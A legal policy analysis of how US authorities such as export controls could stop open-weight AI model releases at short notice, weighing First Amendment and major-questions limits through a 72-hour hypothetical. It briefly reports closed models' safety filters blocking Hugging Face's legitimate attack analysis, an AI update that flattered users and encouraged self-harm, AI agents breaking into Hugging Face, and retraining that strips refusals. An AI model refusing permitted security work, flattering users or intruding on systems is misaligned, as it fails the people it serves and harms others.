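# Legal authorities the US government could use to stop the publication of AI model weights at short notice

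## What a government would be trying to stop, and what it needs to do so lawfully

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it acquires in training. Together with the architecture, which specifies how a computer combines those numbers, they are enough to run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can then download these "open-weight" models, alter them and run them on their own or rented machines. Congress has passed no law specifically to stop such publication. To prevent it at short notice, the US government would have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as controlling exports or mobilising industry for national defence, and it would have to act before the upload or within hours of it.

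### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer publishes weights by uploading files to a host, a site where the public can download them. The main host is Hugging Face, an American company.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. It could stop offering the files, but it has no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing the copies they already have, and it cannot see what they do with them. A company that sells access can monitor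 its customers and cut them off, but it loses these powers when it publishes the weights, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

A government would have little time to stop published weights from spreading. The journalist Tony Peng has written that they "are shared globally in minutes", though the largest models can take hours. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, is 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which takes about three and a half hours to download on a one-gigabit connection and about twenty minutes on a ten-gigabit one. In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published WizardLM 2, realised that they had skipped a required safety test, and deleted it the same day. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* recounts that several people had already downloaded the model and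 put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft controlled the account and needed nobody's permission to remove the files, whereas a government would first have to notice the release, choose a legal power and serve an order.

Officials might worry more about a published model than about an equally capable one behind a company's servers, because the published model's safeguards are weaker. Users can switch off the filters that come with an open-weight model, and further training can remove the refusals built into its weights. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have retrained to remove refusals. Open models are also not far behind closed ones in capability. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.

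Stopping publication would also have drawbacks, including for security. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and by Uren's account finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

### Where an order could act

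Before the upload, only the developer has the files. An order issued then need only bind the developer, who can comply by not uploading them. Such an order would be more effective than any later order could be, but it would also be the most open to constitutional objection, because it forbids a publication that has not yet happened.

Officials could also order the host to refuse the upload or to take the files down afterwards. A host in the United States is easy to find and has strong reasons to comply, and removal would cut off most casual users at once. Determined users might still get copies elsewhere. When the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Some users copy models before any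 ban. The Hugging Face account *backups* lists fifteen models copied from other developers, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Copies on other sites, or mirrors, are harder to take down, and some copies aren't hosted on a site at all. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that within days the model was easy to obtain by torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. A torrent has no central server that a court could order shut down.

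The remaining targets are users and the companies whose computers they rent. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a ban could still prevent much of the use of a forbidden model. Most people would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches all of those companies. MacCarthy considers bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material worth having even though some people break them. The size of the newest models strengthens this argument, since nobody runs 1.56 terabytes of weights on a home computer. But the argument is stronger for a lasting ban on ordinary use than for an emergency stop. If the fear is that one skilled group of attackers will obtain the model once, making it harder to get after its release comes too late.

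### An example: 72 hours' notice

Suppose at noon on a Monday an American laboratory announces that it will publish the weights of a new model at noon on Thursday. Its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. The same afternoon a foreign laboratory, with no office, staff or bank account in the United States, announces the same plan for a model of similar strength. Both intend to upload the weights to an American host, though the foreign laboratory could use one in its own country instead. Neither holds classified information or has signed a contract with the government that limits what it may publish. By Monday evening officials in Washington want both releases stopped, at least until somebody has tested the models.

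Developers sometimes give advance notice of a release. Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page put up before that model's release, counted down the days, hours and minutes. About three days before the release date, US officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

### The four requirements

To stop either release lawfully, the government needs a statute that covers what the laboratory is about to do, a procedure that can produce a binding order before noon on Thursday, and a target that US courts can reach. Its action must also comply with the First Amendment. All four conditions are necessary. A regulation that takes effect in two months would come too late, and an immediate court order would not stop a company that can ignore it.

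The government needs a statute because the President and the agencies have no general power to forbid things for being dangerous. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government's power therefore depends on the statute's wording. An export law, for example, helps against the American laboratory only if posting a file where anyone in the world can download it counts as exporting it. Courts have also grown wary of old statutes being put to large new uses. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance, and the laboratory's lawyers would argue that control over the publication of AI models is such a power.

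Speed depends on the kind of legal instrument.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | Whom it binds | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses over a veto | Everyone it describes | Months to years |
| Regulation | An agency to which a statute gives the power to make rules | Everyone it describes | Months, since the agency must normally publish a draft and take comments; there are exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs |
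| Agency order | An official whom a statute or regulation empowers | The person or company it names | Hours to days |
| Court injunction | A judge, at the request of a party to a lawsuit | The parties, and others who knowingly act with them | Weeks or more; hours for a temporary restraining order |

Export controls show how the instruments fit together. They are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026), and they rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations. They allow BIS to notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, the sort of order Anthropic received in June 2026. If a company defies such a letter or thinks it unlawful, a federal judge hears the dispute. An executive order is an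 instruction from the President to the agencies, and it binds a private company only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power.

A temporary restraining order is a short court order that keeps things as they are until a hearing. A judge can grant one within hours and, in urgent cases, without hearing the other side, but an order granted that way lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The judge will still want to know what law the publication would break, or what other legal right entitles the government to sue, and whether the government is likely to win in the end. The laboratory can also seek a temporary restraining order. If an agency orders it not to publish, it can ask a judge the next day to suspend the agency's order.

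The third requirement comes from the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Ben Vagle writes in Lawfare's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that it remains unclear whether weights are speech. If they are, an order blocking their publication would be a prior restraint, which is a government order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it occurs rather than punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. A requirement to ask permission before speaking also counts as one. In the 1990s the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and a paper about it, and the department refused. Alan Rozenshtein recounts in Lawfare (2024) that a district court treated both the paper and the program's source code as protected speech.

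Any effective stop would have to come before publication, because punishing the laboratory afterwards would not bring the weights back. The government would give this as its reason for acting early. The reason is serious but not new to the courts, since newspapers also cannot take back a secret once they have printed it.

Courts also use two main tests to judge restrictions on speech. Strict scrutiny applies mainly to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the measure is narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses if a less restrictive measure would work. Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules that burden speech but are aimed at something else, such as what a machine does. The government then needs to show only an important interest and that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If weights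 are not speech and publishing them is not expressive conduct, neither test applies, and the government only has to act reasonably and within its statute.

Scholars disagree about how much First Amendment protection AI should receive. One essay in Lawfare contends that language models are a form of pure speech and that restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny. Peter Salib, in the *Washington University Law Review*, places the outputs of AI systems in less protected categories, closer to loudspeakers than to speakers. This disagreement may matter less in the 72-hour case, because stopping software attacks is about as strong an interest as a government can have. Much of the argument would then concern whether a less restrictive measure would work, and weak safeguards help the government here because a laboratory could hardly propose filters that any user can remove.

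The two laboratories differ on the last requirement. The American one has offices, employees and money within reach of a US judge, who can fine it or jail its officers for contempt. The foreign one has none of these within reach, so enforcing an order against it would depend on its own government or its willingness to comply. A US judge could still reach its American host and the American cloud companies. MacCarthy, who favours a ban on models that fail safety tests, concedes that US law "cannot easily reach" offshore facilities and customers, and looks to an agreement with China to fill the gap.

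### The 2024 NTIA report

On July 30, 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President, published a report on open-weight models under an executive order of President Biden. NTIA (2024) favoured openness and concluded, in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time". It recommended that the government collect evidence, build the capacity to respond quickly to specific risks, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

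NTIA's *Policy Approaches* describes several possible restrictions, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and a compulsory staged release in which access widens as the developer studies the effects. It says the government could try to impose these under existing authorities or seek new ones. Restrictions might keep models trained on biological data away from people who want to make weapons, and might deny rival countries a base to build on. The paper also lists drawbacks, including harm to research and the risk that talent would move abroad, and notes that several commenters believe the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. It adds that the risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too.

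BIS did write a rule on weights soon afterwards, in January 2025, but it exempted published ones. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the agency began to rescind the rule that May. The most useful passage in NTIA's report for an emergency is its warning that, without better monitoring, its own method might yield the evidence to justify restricting weights only after models with the dangerous capabilities already existed. In the example, the laboratory's own announcement provides that evidence on Monday at noon.

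## Four views on whether publication can be stopped

Lawyers, scholars and campaigners disagree about whether the government could lawfully stop the releases in the 72-hour example. Some think the executive branch already has the power. Others think that only Congress can provide it, that the First Amendment protects publication, or that the government should leave the weights alone and control something else. Most were writing about a different problem, either NTIA's 2024 inquiry or the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which concerned models running on the company's own servers. Some of their arguments are stronger, and others weaker, when applied to a file that a laboratory is about to upload.

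### The executive already has the power

The Commerce Department has already shut down AI models at a few hours' notice. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026). Officials in the 72-hour case would want roughly the same result, a pause of three weeks that ends with safety concessions.

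Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division. The government did not publish the legal basis for its order, but he thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS export rules. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS's licensing letters to single companies are called "is informed" letters. The agency had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the June order was one.

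BIS might claim to control a model's dangerous outputs, foreigners' use of the running model, or the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" because they are themselves the item of technology. The authority to control use over the internet is much more doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers who use software on American servers, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so if the order covered all foreign use of the models, Commerce's legal position was weak. A laboratory that posts its weights for anyone to download does send the technology abroad, so officials could argue that an order against publication would have a firmer legal basis than the order they issued.

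They would still have to deal with the published exclusion, under which technology and software made freely available to the public generally fall outside the EAR. They would need to show either that weights remain under BIS's control until the upload is complete or that BIS can narrow the exclusion in time.

The government would also need to overcome the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. He compared a few lines of Python for a small model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't find meaning in the list of numbers.

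He conceded that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. But he answered that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, and so don't need the weights. That answer is less persuasive where the weights are the only way to get the model, as they may be when a small laboratory publishes a model it can't host. He also conceded that a developer might publish weights as a protest against regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more expression than necessary.

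The June episode is better evidence of how quickly the government can act than of whether it acted lawfully. Anthropic obeyed the letter at once, but that does not show whether a judge would have upheld it. Rozenshtein himself calls the legal framework only plausible on its face.

### Congress must act first

Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that no federal agency has the authority to restrict the publication of open weights. Alex Mark was a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want a licensing system that would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, as aircraft makers and drug companies must do for their products. They think the courts would strike down such a system if an agency created it under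 existing statutes.

Their main reason is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not push the power industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise such a large change. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing would raise a question of similar importance, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that claimed power over weights under an old statute would therefore have to persuade judges that its reading was right.

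They then look for a clear authorisation and find none. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can regulate a general-purpose model as such. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which in their reading exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

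This argument is strongest against a permanent licensing system, but the 72-hour case calls for a smaller measure. A letter telling one company to hold back one model for a few weeks does not restructure an industry, and the government's lawyers would tell a judge so. Mark and Scher acknowledge that emergency-powers legislation may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. They also wrote nine months before Commerce's letter to Anthropic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which publishes the work under a later title, describes Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point for further analysis.

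Rozenshtein partly shares this view. He finds the June order legally plausible but objects that the letter set no standards and rested on disputed facts. If the government means to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, he writes, Congress will have to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Mark and Scher want legislation because they think the government lacks this power, while Rozenshtein is concerned that it may already have the power without limits. On Monday evening, officials can send a letter and defend it in court if Rozenshtein is right, but they can only ask the laboratory to wait if Mark and Scher are right and no emergency statute applies.

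Some people in the industry also want legislation. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes making safety testing compulsory for every model, wherever it comes from. On Mark and Scher's account, a requirement that broad would also need a new statute.

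### Publishing weights is protected speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, represented Daniel Bernstein in his challenge to the export rules on encryption. In a June 2026 article, EFF applied the principle it fought for in that case, that "code is speech", to the order against Anthropic. It argued that people need access to software tools to express themselves, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It also objected that the government took no action against other models with similar hacking abilities.

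EFF also makes a retaliation argument, which does not depend on whether weights are speech. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. EFF told the courts that this was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public stance, and a judge suspended the designation. EFF suspects that the export order may have been further punishment. A laboratory ordered to withhold its weights could make the same argument, but it would need evidence of the officials' motives, and nothing in the 72-hour example suggests that the American laboratory has quarrelled with the government.

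The fullest case for treating weights themselves as speech dates from NTIA's inquiry. In a joint comment in March 2024, advocacy groups and academics led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation, and the browser maker Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and obstruct scientific discussion. Two days later, in a longer comment of its own, CDT (2024) conceded that weights are not code but something closer to a vast machine-readable database, and that nobody can understand them by looking at them. Rozenshtein relies on the same fact, and courts might find it important because the encryption decisions depended partly on programmers' ability to read source code.

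CDT nonetheless suggests that weights may be more expressive than encryption software. They mathematically reflect a vast amount of human writing and images, and a person who runs them receives text and pictures. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information as well as a right to speak. On this reasoning, a court should ask what people can learn or make by running the file, rather than dismiss it because they can't read it unaided. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argues that the First Amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication and use of open models.

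If that is right, an order in the 72-hour case is a prior restraint. CDT ranks requiring a licence before publishing weights among the options that raise the most serious constitutional questions. It argues that such a requirement would almost certainly fail without clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick access to a judge. Even under the more lenient test that one court applied to encryption controls, the government had to show that the harm it feared was real and not conjectural.

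In 2024 CDT could argue that this evidence did not exist. It cited an exercise by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 and found slight improvements, too small to be statistically significant. CDT also thought the danger of AI-assisted hacking was unproven. That claim is out of date, because OpenAI's models chained together several previously unknown software flaws in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. CDT's legal argument still holds, but a laboratory whose own tests show that its model can write working attacks could hardly call the danger conjectural.

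A Lawfare essay treats language models as pure speech because of how developers make them and what they are made of. This is a stronger claim than CDT's, though the essay accepts that lawmakers may still regulate AI systems. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a model's outputs are not really messages from one human to another. For example, a chatbot can name a favourite Beatle that nobody at the company that made it would choose. The piece accepts that weights and outputs may still have some First Amendment protection. Vagle, also writing in Lawfare, argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules.

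### The file is the wrong target

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish their weights, but only at the right "chokepoints", the places where a government can control what people do.

Stout (2026) makes a similar argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, based on the dispute over Kimi K3. On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, had trained it by distillation, using outputs taken on an industrial scale from Anthropic's Fable. He also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers reached through Thailand. Stout points out that the government was complaining about fraudulent access and forbidden chips, not the publication of the weights, and that controlling the weights would not have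 prevented either.

Weights are also hard to control. Quantum computers, which came under US export controls in 2024, need bulky refrigerators and shielding that officials can trace, whereas weights cost almost nothing to copy. An embargo also can't cut off revenue from a model that its developer gives away. Stout thinks the limits of the available legal tools support the same conclusion. Placing a company on the Entity List restricts what others may export to it, but Americans can still download models it has published. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict foreign-linked transactions in an emergency, exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects measures against services and transactions to fare better in court.

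He would give much of the work to companies that sell access to models, since they can see new accounts, payments and query patterns long before a regulator could. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Stout has less faith in export controls than Khawam does, and doubts that they achieve much even on hardware. He calls the chip restrictions expensive speed bumps that have pushed Chinese firms to replace American suppliers, though he would still monitor physical infrastructure. An essay in Just Security adds that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

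This approach is almost no help on Monday evening. The American laboratory in the example has stolen no outputs and smuggled no chips, and it is the company that would police access to its model. Stout is right that the weights of published models are already scattered around the world, but this file is in one place until Thursday noon. His advice makes more sense as a long-term policy, in which the government accepts that capable models will spread and tries to spread defensive tools just as widely. He believes open models may be the only affordable way to protect billions of devices.

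### Where the views divide

Rozenshtein and Stout disagree less about existing statutes than they seem to, and they can both be right, because they have different files in mind. Rozenshtein, who says that weights fit the export rules, is thinking of weights that a company keeps on its servers. Stout is thinking of files that anyone can already download when he says that freely published software generally falls outside those rules. The laboratory's file is in between, since it is still private but the laboratory has promised it to everyone, and the outcome may depend on whether a court treats it as private or as published. Mark and Scher would add that a plausible reading of a statute is not enough, because a power this large needs clear words from Congress.

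Some who disagree about whether publication can be stopped agree about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Mark and Scher agree with Rozenshtein that it probably does not, though they advise lawmakers to plan as if it did. CDT and Rozenshtein agree that people cannot read weights, but disagree about whether weights are protected anyway because people can run them and read the output.

The views also differ on how quickly the government could use the law. Defenders of executive power can point to Anthropic's letter, which took effect the day it arrived. Mark and Scher expect that creating a new agency could take years, and that reviews and public comment on an ordinary rule could take seven months or more, not counting drafting. But a letter is faster partly because it omits the published criteria and outside comment that make a rule easier to defend, which leaves it open to the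 objections of EFF and Rozenshtein.

Even a complete legal victory for the executive might change little abroad. The day after Anthropic received its letter, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised them as free of borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have built the model well before the letter, so the order did not cause the release, but customers who had lost access to Fable could download a substitute that weekend. Threats also failed to stop a release in July. On the day of Kratsios's accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on July 16 but had not yet released the weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma 2026) reports that Moonshot published them on July 27, five days after Bessent's warning.

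## Whether export control law reaches files given away to everyone

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than it fits online access, but the EAR exclude published software that is freely available. To stop the American laboratory in the 72-hour example, BIS would have to show that the rules still cover the laboratory's file on Monday and that they cover posting it.

### How the rules apply to an item

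An exporter has to settle three things in order: whether the item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies it, and whether an item of that class needs a licence for the country, recipient and use in question. If the item is not subject to the EAR, BIS has no jurisdiction over it under these rules, and the exporter can stop there. Even an item that is subject to the EAR may not need a licence.

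Under section 734.3, the EAR covers every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American components or technology. Items include software and technology as well as goods. The EAR defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something.

BIS classed weights as technology in 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay, also says that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology. The laboratory could answer that weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because only a computer can use them. This argument would gain it little, because object code is software, which the EAR also cover. The one difference is that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so the laboratory could share the weights with foreign employees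 in the United States without a licence.

BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, each under an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). It calls everything else subject to the rules "EAR99". It can also give a new item a temporary number while it decides on a permanent one, as it did in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow rules for niche, closed-weight systems.

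Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on who receives the item and where. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of an American company that could send a piece of technical information to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, might need a licence to show it to a South African in the United States, and might be forbidden to send it to a Russian in Russia. Even EAR99 items generally need a licence for embargoed countries such as Cuba and North Korea. Other rules require licences for particular users and uses, whether or not the item is on the list.

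A laboratory cannot make a file public and also screen out Russians, so a licence requirement for a single country would in practice hold up the whole release.

BIS could deal with classification and licensing quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, the kind Anthropic received, which can impose a licence requirement on an item that has no entry on the list. But the letter applies only to items that are already subject to the EAR, so it cannot cover software that the regulations exclude.

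### The published exclusion

Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes information and software that "are published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of the regulation) as of August 2026, defines unclassified technology or software as published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and posting on public websites.

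The State Department's arms-export rules have a similar exclusion, but it covers only listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and certain university research. Just Security explains that both exclusions exist because controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate.

The exclusion depends on how the developer releases the file. Meta's original LLaMA weights were not published in this sense until somebody leaked them. A developer would also lose the exclusion by forbidding users to pass on copies. Most open-weight licences allow copying, though some limit use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. BIS might call this term a restriction, but the term limits what a few large companies may do with the model and does not stop anyone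 from sharing it.

The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" under section 734.7 because the exclusion covers widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful for Fable, because the public could use the model but not obtain the software. The argument is much stronger for a laboratory that plans to give the file away.

### Whether BIS can require a licence for the upload

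The government would argue that the exclusion for published software covers only software that "has been" made available, so the weights remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations until the public can download them. On this reading, the Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence while the file is still private, and publishing the weights without one would be a violation even though they would then be public.

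Another part of section 734.7 supports the government. It treats some material as published before the public has it, but only when an author sends it, in the hope of publication, to co-authors, editors, reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of open conferences. BIS would hardly have needed this provision if an intention to publish were enough. The list does not include hosts such as Hugging Face. The laboratory could compare the host to a journal, and the provision does cover algorithms and computer-readable datasets. But a host normally accepts whatever its users upload, without an editor deciding whether to publish it.

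The laboratory would answer that the exclusion protects the act of publishing. The regulation lists posting on the internet as one way software becomes published. If BIS could forbid the posting, the exclusion would protect people who copy software from a website but not the person who first put it there. *Publicly Available (EAR)*, the University of Washington's guidance for its own researchers, supports the laboratory's reading by counting "information that will be published" as publicly available, but it does not bind BIS.

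The government's reading would also have odd results for ordinary software. An American who posts a free calendar program makes it available to people in Cuba, and exporting even an EAR99 item to Cuba requires a licence. If the program remained subject to the EAR until after the upload, its author would arguably need a licence to post it, as would almost everyone else who gives software away, but BIS does not require them to get one.

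BIS would also have to identify an export, which is ordinarily a transmission out of the United States or a release of technology to a foreign person inside it. If the laboratory sends its file to an American host with servers in the United States, the file does not leave the country until somebody abroad downloads it, and by then it is available to the public. The government could argue that the laboratory causes those downloads and is responsible for them. Its case would be simpler if the host stored the file abroad or let foreign employees handle it before release, but a careful laboratory could avoid both.

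The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) define export separately for encryption software, and that definition includes making a program available for people abroad to download. The definition already appears in a 2001 copy of the EAR on cr.yp.to, Daniel Bernstein's website. The government could have applied it to all software but limited it to encryption, which suggests that posting other software is not ordinarily an export.

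As the law is now written, the laboratory has the better argument. The June order did not test that argument, because Anthropic never proposed to publish its weights. A letter might still delay the release. A company can be liable for a civil export violation it did not intend, so the laboratory's lawyers might prefer to ask a judge before uploading the weights.

If the laboratory defied the letter, BIS could seek to punish it but would have trouble controlling copies of the file. The file would be available to everyone without restriction, so other people could argue that it was published and that they were free to repost it. BIS would have to change the exclusion to control those copies.

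### The exceptions for encryption and firearms

BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion for published material, both for files that make a machine do something. One covers encryption software, which remains subject to the EAR after publication if it falls under ECCN 5D002. This exception does not apply to freely available object code if the matching source code meets conditions set elsewhere in the rules. A printed book of encryption source code is also not subject to the EAR, although the same code on a disk is.

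The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contained only the exception for encryption. In January 2020 BIS added a second exception, for files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, when somebody posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Such a file remains subject to the EAR however many people have downloaded it. The exception does not cover a book about gunsmithing, or a drawing that someone would have to convert into machine instructions.

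BIS could add a similar paragraph that might keep published weights above a certain capability subject to the EAR. The published exclusion is part of BIS's own regulations, and the agency has amended section 734.7 several times since 2016. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the emergency-powers statute, IEEPA, protects informational materials in a way that the EAR do not. BIS would also need to classify the weights or impose a licence requirement in some other way, because being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs a licence.

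The firearms exception is the closer precedent because a printer turns a design file into a gun, and a computer turns weights into a working model, without anybody having to read the file. But a file for a pistol frame has one use, whereas a model that can write attacks on software can also repair software, translate documents and tutor children. An exception for all advanced weights would affect a whole industry, and its opponents would invoke the major questions doctrine. BIS could defend an exception more easily if it covered only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests, as the laboratory's model has.

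The firearms rule also shows how litigation can delay such a change. On March 6, 2020, before the rule took effect, a court blocked part of it, which kept some of the technology and software under the State Department's arms rules. A higher court later lifted the injunction, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced the transfer on June 1, 2021, more than sixteen months after BIS had issued the rule. No second set of controls would cover weights during a similar delay. Congress has exempted export rules from most of the usual rulemaking procedure, so BIS might be able to issue an exception for weights quickly, but a judge could still suspend it before Thursday.

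### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS has regulated weights directly only once. On January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The classification applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 38 per cent of that threshold. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes a licence requirement that applied worldwide, although companies based in certain allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met security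 conditions. The rule also covered some weights trained abroad with American technology.

BIS exempted any model whose weights had been published, as defined in section 734.7. It explained that the economic and social benefits of allowing developers to publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The government could quote this explanation in support of its power, because BIS treated publication as something it was choosing to allow and might later forbid. The laboratory could also quote it, because BIS was writing about permission to publish and so must have understood the exemption to protect developers who were about to publish as well as those who already had.

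The rule's security guidelines for foreign data centres are clearer, because they include an "Exemption for Intentional Publication". It stops the guidelines from applying to the deliberate publication of weights, data or code, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The exemption covers only the guidelines, but it shows that BIS distinguished a developer's decision to publish from a theft or a leak.

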